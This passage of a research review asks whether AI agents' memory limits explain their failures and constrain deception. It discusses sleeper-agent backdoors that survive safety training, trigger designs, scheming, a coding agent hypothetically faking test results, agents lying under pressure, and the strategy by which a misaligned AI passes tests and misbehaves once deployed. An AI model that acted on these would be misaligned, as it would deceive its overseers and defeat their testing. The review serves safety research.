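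Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the models' failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, however, the correlation is 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their memory was full. The correlation therefore cannot rule out forgetting as a cause. These results don't show that forgetting caused the failures either, because a model that uses fewer tokens per day will take more days to reach either point.

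The records of individual runs are better evidence. Typically, an agent read that a delivery would arrive on a certain day, tried to restock that morning before the goods had come, and concluded that something had gone badly wrong. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Checking the inventory later would have solved the problem. In these runs, the agent misread information it had, then treated its mistaken conclusion as fact.

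Loss of earlier information is a more plausible cause of failure in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), where an agent runs a start-up for a simulated year. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, so it must write down anything it needs to remember for longer. About a third of the available jobs come from clients who secretly make the work nearly impossible to finish on time. The agent has to recognize these clients from repeated failures, but in two thirds of runs it never noted any client to avoid. These clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies, and use of the scratchpad was the best predictor of success.

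An agent that writes no note may have forgotten the failures or never noticed the pattern. Stronger models may also take better notes. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could restore the record of earlier failures just before the agent decides whether to accept another job from the same client. If it declined, the problem would probably be lost information, whereas if it still accepted, the problem would be how it used the record.

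*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent databases to query while it runs a start-up for 500 days, so it can look up recorded facts after they leave its context. The models still struggled to combine planning, information gathering and adaptation.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run an online shop for a simulated year and summarize their own long histories. The best agent, Qwen3.7-Max, finished with average assets of about 59,000 yuan, compared with 218,000 for three people who had never run an online business. The people handled 9,442 orders to the agent's 1,929, at a lower profit margin. Selling too little at a high margin looks more like poor strategy than forgetting. The agent also neglected the shop at times, using a tool in only 22 percent of its scheduled decision periods during its least active 30 days, while the people acted in all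 of theirs.

A simple program with fixed rules also took part, each day removing inactive products and those with supply problems and replacing them using that day's market report. It finished with 24,000 yuan, ahead of 6 of the 16 combinations of language model and agent software, although its rules required almost no memory. Agent software with built-in memory tools raised average assets by 53 percent over a minimal version, but it also added planning and code execution, so the gain may not have come from memory.

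## Does deceptive behaviour need a long memory?

The vending-machine agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI was confused, but safety researchers also worry about agents that mislead people on purpose, perhaps for weeks or months. If such deception required a long memory, measuring an agent's memory horizon would help predict which deceptions it could carry out. No published study appears to have used a measured memory horizon to predict deception. The case for a link rests on arguments, though other experiments provide evidence about their premises.

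Deceptive behaviour here means stating something the agent has reason to believe is false, or behaving well only while someone seems to be watching. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use the narrower idea of a "knowing falsehood", a statement that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a claim if its context contains clear evidence for the claim, if it states the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if its training instilled the belief. With this definition, they don't have to establish what a neural network intends.

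Deceptions differ in how much of the past they require.

| Behaviour | What the agent needs when it acts | Where it can get this |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a false story consistent | The story so far | Its state, the transcript, or a fixed habit of giving the same false answer |
| Reacting late to an earlier event | Whether the event happened | Its state, its notes, or lasting effects of the event |
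| Waiting for an opportunity | A way to recognize the opportunity | Its weights and the present input |
| Acting differently when nobody seems to be watching | A way to recognize that nobody is watching | Its weights and the present input |

An agent can wait for an opportunity to misbehave without remembering anything. It can behave well at every step without an opportunity and misbehave at the first step with one. Only a late reaction has to depend on whether a particular event happened earlier in the episode.

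### The exclusion argument

Suppose a coding agent reads on turn 5 that nobody will review its work for the rest of the month. On turn 300 it skips a test and reports that the test passed. If the agent's memory covers only 100 turns, one could argue that the message on turn 5 cannot be the reason:

1. The behaviour depends on an event at least $k$ steps back. Here, $k$ is 295.
2. Nothing the agent now sees, including its own notes and outputs, reveals that event.
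3. The agent's actions depend on nothing older than $m$ steps, with $m$ less than $k$. Here, $m$ is 100.

If all three premises hold, the agent cannot behave this way. Let $E$ be the event, $W$ everything the agent has read or written in the last $m$ steps, and $A$ its action. By premise 3, the event can affect the action only through $W$, so the action cannot contain more information about the event than $W$ does:

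$$I(A; E) \le I(W; E).$$

Applying Premise 2 to the whole window makes the right-hand side zero. The same reasoning applies when the window gives only weak evidence about whether the message arrived. If the best possible guess from the last 100 turns is right 60 percent of the time, an agent that tries to skip tests only after such a message will make the intended choice at most 60 percent of the time.

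This conclusion rules out only a dependence on the message from turn 5. The agent could still skip tests and lie about them for some other reason.

### Dispositions stored in the weights

Premise 1 is false for many of the deceptions that matter. For example, the coding agent might skip tests whenever the current page shows no reviewer's name. Training would have put this rule in its weights, so the agent could follow it with a context length of 1, without remembering anything from earlier in the episode.

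Researchers study such rules by training a model to behave normally except when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) divides the triggers used against game-playing agents into instant ones, which appear in a single observation, and sequential ones, which take several steps. An agent needs no memory to respond to an instant trigger. The sequential trigger in the paper's illustration takes four steps, so a four-step window would be enough to recognize it.

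The best-known study of this kind in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the planted behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation without being safe. The weights preserved the behaviour, so a model could respond to its trigger without information from any earlier conversation.

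Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only its denial was a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not tell the lie from the honest answer. A probe on the models' internal activations detected 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Measuring how far back each model uses information would not have distinguished them, because the relevant difference came from training rather than from the conversation.

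Concerns about long-term deception mostly involve dispositions of this kind. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training because this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. A schemer's goals extend beyond the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training directly pushes the model to do well. If an AI takeover will not be possible for at least six months, a schemer may still start preparing for it immediately. A model that wants only reward within a shorter episode has no incentive to help with those preparations, and might even report other AIs that do.

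An agent can pursue a goal six months ahead without a memory that reaches six months back. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term "deceptive alignment", illustrates it with an imaginary robot that wants to go to place B, although its trainers want it to go to place A. The robot goes to A in two training episodes, so that training does not change its goal, and to B in the three episodes after training. It could start every episode with an empty state, as long as its weights contained the goal and the strategy and its current input showed whether training was over. The paper accordingly treats the robot in successive episodes as a series of "successor agents", linked by changes to the parameters.

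Carlsmith mentions a more extreme version from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI might behave well until it sees an input that humans could not yet have produced, such as the factors of a certain very large number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, without using information from earlier in the episode.

How often training produces such goals is uncertain. In 2023, Carlsmith knew of no naturally arising schemer. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reported that trained systems had sometimes pursued unintended goals in new situations, but that nobody had yet seen this produce long-horizon goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite more recent incidents in which autonomous agents escaped from their test environments and tried to mislead people. These incidents are serious, but an agent could behave this way in pursuit of a goal that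 ends with the task.

### Traces in the transcript and the world

Even when a deception depends on an old event, premise 2 may fail because more recent information reveals that event. The coding agent could have written "no review this month" in its notes, or a calendar on the current page could show that the reviewers are away.

A language model that has told a lie usually gets information about that lie from the transcript. In an experiment in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers instructed models, in either the system prompt or the user's message, to deceive. They used questions the models could answer correctly, then asked a follow-up question.

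| Model and place of the instruction | Deceptive first answers | Of these, still deceptive at the follow-up | Of these, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 383 of 543 | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 of 583 | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 of 583 | 73% | 88% |
| o1 Preview, user's message | 178 of 571 | 47% | 60% |
| Gemini, user's message | 544 of 580 | 7% | 59% |

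Gemini lied most often at first but almost always gave up the lie one question later. o1 maintained a consistent lie in 69 percent of the cases where it had started one, compared with 4 percent for Gemini (the product of the last two columns). The lag was a single turn for every model, and a follow-up question normally reaches a model together with its previous answer, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the differences.

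A transcript's layout can also provide information. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a planted behaviour that depends only on the number of the current turn in a conversation. Rewording any earlier message would not affect the trigger, so an experimenter who tested old messages this way, one at a time, would find no long-range dependence. The model still needs some way to tell how many turns have passed, and a full transcript provides one. Cutting the transcript to the last few turns would remove this information unless the software displayed the turn number elsewhere.

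In games, the current state may show that the trigger has occurred. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) considers triggers that consist of a sequence of moves by an opponent. It divides the possible states into those where the sequence has happened and those where it has not, and assigns a different policy to each group. The combined policy needs only the current state, because the state is assumed to include whether the sequence has happened. This assumption has to be tested for each game, since a captured piece stays off the board but a gesture may leave no trace.

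*AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use tools across several business applications, where a tool's result can alter stored records and a later action can hide a failure. *AgentDecept* argues that the length of an interaction does not capture such dependencies, so it evaluates each claim when the agent makes it and tracks later corrections. This matters for the exclusion argument because an agent that falsified a record on turn 5 can read the false record on turn 300 and repeat it without retaining any memory of the falsification.

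Some memory systems last longer than a single episode. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers misaligned values that arise well into a model's deployment and spread through a long-term memory bank. Checks on the newly trained model could miss them. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that add-on memory systems already work well enough to create new alignment issues in competent agents. A short context window is no reason to accept premise 2 for such an agent, and an investigator would also have to search the memory bank.

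### Agents trained to react late

Experiments show that recurrent networks can be trained to react to an event long after it has disappeared from view. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained LSTM agents to cross a grid without falling into holes. Each agent saw only the 3×3 block of squares around it. It normally earned a reward for reaching the top right corner. In episodes where a planted signal appeared for a single step, it earned the reward for reaching the top left corner instead.

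The agent learned both behaviours well on large grids. On grids with 27 rows, 27 columns and 27 holes, it reached the hidden destination in 99.6 percent of 1,000 trials with the signal. In a separate analysis on grids of this size, Yang and colleagues showed the agent the signal at step 12. It still had at least 14 rows to cross, so the signal had to influence its route for at least 14 more steps.

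Yang and colleagues also found where the network held the information. Over 350 runs, many of its units did not react to the signal or reacted only briefly, but a few moved to a new level and stayed there. When they changed the values of some of these few units by hand, the agent switched destination but continued to avoid holes. The stored value therefore controls the choice, as it does in the latch agent.

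Such a latch can also switch by accident. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the same agent went to the hidden destination every time, although no signal had appeared. An ordinary sequence of observations had changed the value of the same kind of unit between about steps 23 and 30. A late change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the expected trigger occurred.

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trained LSTM agents that compete against another player in simulated sports to lose after the opponent briefly behaved in a certain way. They assumed that an LSTM's memory would fade over time and last at most hundreds of steps, so they trained the losing behaviour to work quickly. The average time to lose ranged from 40 to 223 steps across the games, compared with 61 to 266 for an agent that did nothing.

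The agent's win rate was 17 to 37 percentage points lower when the opponent gave the signal. In a race between four-legged robots, for example, it fell from 49.9 to 23.8 percent. Further training on ordinary games recovered only 7 to 15 points of the win rate in three of the four games and lowered it slightly in the fourth.

These results are weaker evidence of memory than those of Yang and colleagues. Once the agent has started to lose, its posture and position have changed, and a policy without memory might keep losing from there. The opponent's signal may also leave the opponent in an unusual place. Wang and colleagues did not swap the agent's memory while keeping the bodies in the same positions, so the drop in winning rate is a total effect. Their assumption about memory length guided the design, but they did not measure that length and use it to predict how long the planted behaviour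 would last.

#### Why an ordinary measurement can miss the dependence

An investigator might test the grid agent without knowing about the signal. In episodes without the signal, the latch stays in its normal position, so a window test would detect only the memory needed for ordinary navigation. If the signal appeared by chance in one episode out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 episodes would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Even if the sample included such an episode, it would barely change the average. Premise 3 can therefore seem well supported and still be false.

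If the latch has saturated, gradients can fail to show the dependence even in an episode that contains the signal. An investigator would have to compare a history that contains the signal with one that doesn't, so they would need to at least suspect what the signal is.

When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cannot compute a policy's derivatives, they train a small substitute network on the same task and measure that instead. This measurement may give a rough idea of how much memory the task requires. But a substitute trained on the ordinary task would never learn the planted behaviour, so its memory horizon would give no information about that behaviour.

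#### Hard limits

An architectural limit avoids the sampling problem because it applies to rare inputs as well as common ones. Suppose that at every step, software gives an agent only its last 100 observations, computes everything afresh from them, and discards the result. Premise 3 is then true by construction, whatever the agent learned in training.

The reset has to be complete, because stored keys and values, summaries, files and weight changes can all carry older information past the window. The million-move Towers of Hanoi system came close to a complete reset, since an early event could influence a later call only through the position of the disks and the previous move.

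A recurrent network that provably contracts has a softer limit on memory, because old inputs can still have a small influence. Even a tiny influence could change the choice between two actions with nearly equal scores, so the argument needs a margin between the scores as well as a bound on the influence.

A hard limit may remove memory the agent needs for its work. If a task requires 500 observations, a shorter window makes the agent worse at it, but a window of 500 still lets it react to something it observed 400 steps earlier. The exclusion argument can therefore rule out only delays longer than the window the task requires, unless the developers accept worse performance. For a long task, most of the worrying delays may remain possible.

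### Remembering more than the task needs

If an agent uses a lot of memory on a task that needs little, the surplus might serve a hidden purpose. For example, an agent that reacts late to a trigger must hold information that its official task doesn't require. But surplus memory is a useful warning sign only if ordinary agents rarely have it.

Agents with nothing planted in them are often sensitive to old observations that they do not need. On the pole-balancing task, which needs almost no memory, three of the four architectures had a Temporal Range of about 10 steps or more, although the formula inflates such scores. The POPGym Arcade agents of Wang and colleagues are better evidence, since they were sensitive to old screens that they did not need.

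Surplus memory would be weak evidence that an agent has a hidden late reaction. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has such a reaction, and that all of these agents and three quarters of ordinary agents show surplus memory. Finding surplus memory then raises the probability of a hidden reaction from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 750. Not finding it would rule out a hidden reaction only because the example assumes that every agent with one shows surplus memory. Its absence would not rule out a disposition that responds to present cues.

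Retained information is an even weaker sign, since the untrained recurrent networks of Wang and colleagues also retained plenty. A strange action long after a strange observation doesn't have to come from a plan either, because a single corrupted frame can cause such an action.

Yang and colleagues looked for a more specific sign. In their comparison, only the agent with the planted behaviour had units whose values moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time. They warned against treating this as proof, because an honest agent might need such a unit to remember that it is making a long detour around an obstacle. They suggested monitoring the units for abnormal values, then resetting the affected units or alerting the user. Editing a suspicious unit and seeing where the agent goes would be more informative than measuring how long the unit holds its value.

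When an agent scores well but looks back further than its task requires, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recommend a simpler network or a shorter context, though they note that the extra memory may be harmless. A shorter context with a full reset would also remove any reaction delayed by more than the length of that context, even one that nobody suspected.

### Tests shorter than the delay

A 100-step evaluation cannot show a reaction that comes 500 steps after its cause. If an agent can use information from 500 steps back, the evaluation leaves those longer delays untested. Measuring the agent's used horizon therefore identifies which delays a test for late reactions should cover.

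A test as long as the horizon can still miss the behaviour, because the event and the later situation in which the agent reacts to it must both occur during the test. The grid agent could complete any number of episodes without revealing its hidden destination if the signal never appeared. A five-turn test would also miss a behaviour tied to turn 8 of a conversation, even if the agent did not depend on anything said in the earlier turns.

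#### Deception in long interactions

The largest set of results on deception over linked tasks comes from *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 language models as consultants to a start-up company. Each model worked through 14 tasks that built on one another, with up to three attempts per task, while a second model supervised it and gave feedback. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw money or survey data going missing. A third model then read the history and marked each interaction as deceptive or not. Each consultant model went through the whole series of tasks 20 times, with the same events as the other models.

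The share of interactions marked as deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for DeepSeek V3-0324. In a closer study of two models, deception generally became more common as pressure increased, although GPT-4o deceived less under the most extreme pressure than under high pressure. Most of the deception consisted of making things up rather than leaving things out or answering evasively.

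Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss such failures. GPT-4o deceived in 64 percent of interactions in their study, compared with 29 percent on the short benchmark DeceptionBench. For o4-mini, they compare a 31 percent deception rate in their study with a 5 percent failure rate on a single-turn test. These gaps don't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks, the pressure and the way of counting failures also differed. The single-turn test for o4-mini measured refusals rather than deception.

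A more direct comparison varied how much of the history the auditing model could read. The model found 7.1 percent more deceptive cases when it read the whole history up to the interaction than when it read only the step after each event. Up to 12.6 percent of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or misrepresentations that came several turns after the event. Xu and colleagues call this delayed share substantial, but it amounts to at most about nine cases for every 1,000 found with the short view, or less than 1 percent of all the deception they detected.

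This comparison also concerns the auditor's memory, not the consultant's. The auditor has to read the survey from the second task to notice that a figure in the final report contradicts it. The consultant may have forgotten the survey and invented a new figure. A shorter memory could therefore make a model look more deceptive, because a model that has forgotten the facts has more occasion to invent them. Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, the invented figure would be a knowing falsehood only if the model believed it to be false.

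The qualitative cases have the same ambiguity. Gemini 2.5 Pro's supervisor repeatedly told it to identify the source of each citation more precisely. The model said it had absorbed the requirement but kept citing incorrectly. Its claim was false, but it may have failed to apply an instruction it could still read, as the drifting stock-trading agents did. Xu and colleagues gave every model its maximum context length, so their results cannot show whether deception depends on how much the model remembers.

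To test the prediction directly, one team could plant late reactions with different delays in some agents and leave others alone. A second team, without knowing which were which, would measure each agent's used horizon and predict the longest delay at which it could misbehave. The study would then need to check whether these predictions were better than those from ordinary behavioural tests using the same resources. For delays too long to run in full, history swaps could place the agent at the moment of decision with a memory of either past.

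### Erasing the memory of the test

Limiting an AI's memory may help control deception more than measuring its memory helps predict it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a case in which a developer tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI is either aligned with the developer or misaligned, and it can take a good or a bad action in each test and in deployment. A misaligned AI that knows when it is being tested will take the good action in the test and the bad one in deployment, so the developer learns nothing from the test.

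Chen and colleagues let the developer erase the AI's memory between episodes and make tests look exactly like the real task. The AI knows how the procedure works but not which stage it has reached. It therefore has to use the same probability $\gamma$ of taking the good action every time. For a misaligned AI, no deployment is worth 0, a bad action in deployment is worth $R$, and a good action there is worth −1. If the developer deploys only after $N$ good test results in a row, the AI's expected payoff is

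$$\gamma^N\left[(1-\gamma)R - \gamma\right].$$

The factor $\gamma^N$ is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is the average payoff once deployed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the AI's best choice,

$$\gamma^* = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With $R = 1$, a misaligned AI passes a single test 25 percent of the time, three tests 5 percent of the time, and ten tests about 0.04 percent of the time. An aligned AI always passes. If the bad action is worth much more to the misaligned AI ($R = 9$), it takes more care to reach deployment and passes ten tests 13 percent of the time. But it then takes the good action in 82 percent of deployments, because it cannot tell deployment from testing.

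Forgetting alone would not stop an AI from telling testing apart from deployment if its present input reveals the difference, as when it sees real customers in deployment but obvious imitations in testing. Chen and colleagues prove that if the AI receives only noisy clues about which stage it is in, the developer can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly with enough tests. Their proof assumes the AI calculates its best strategy exactly, which a trained network may not do.

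An AI that remembers its tests is harder to screen. The developer can keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random, but this works only if the developer has to follow the random choice. The developer must sometimes deploy an AI that might be misaligned after tests that give no reassurance, and a misaligned AI would then certainly take the bad action. A developer who is free to reconsider would refuse to deploy it. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, testing an AI with perfect recall is no better than deciding from the developer's prior beliefs.
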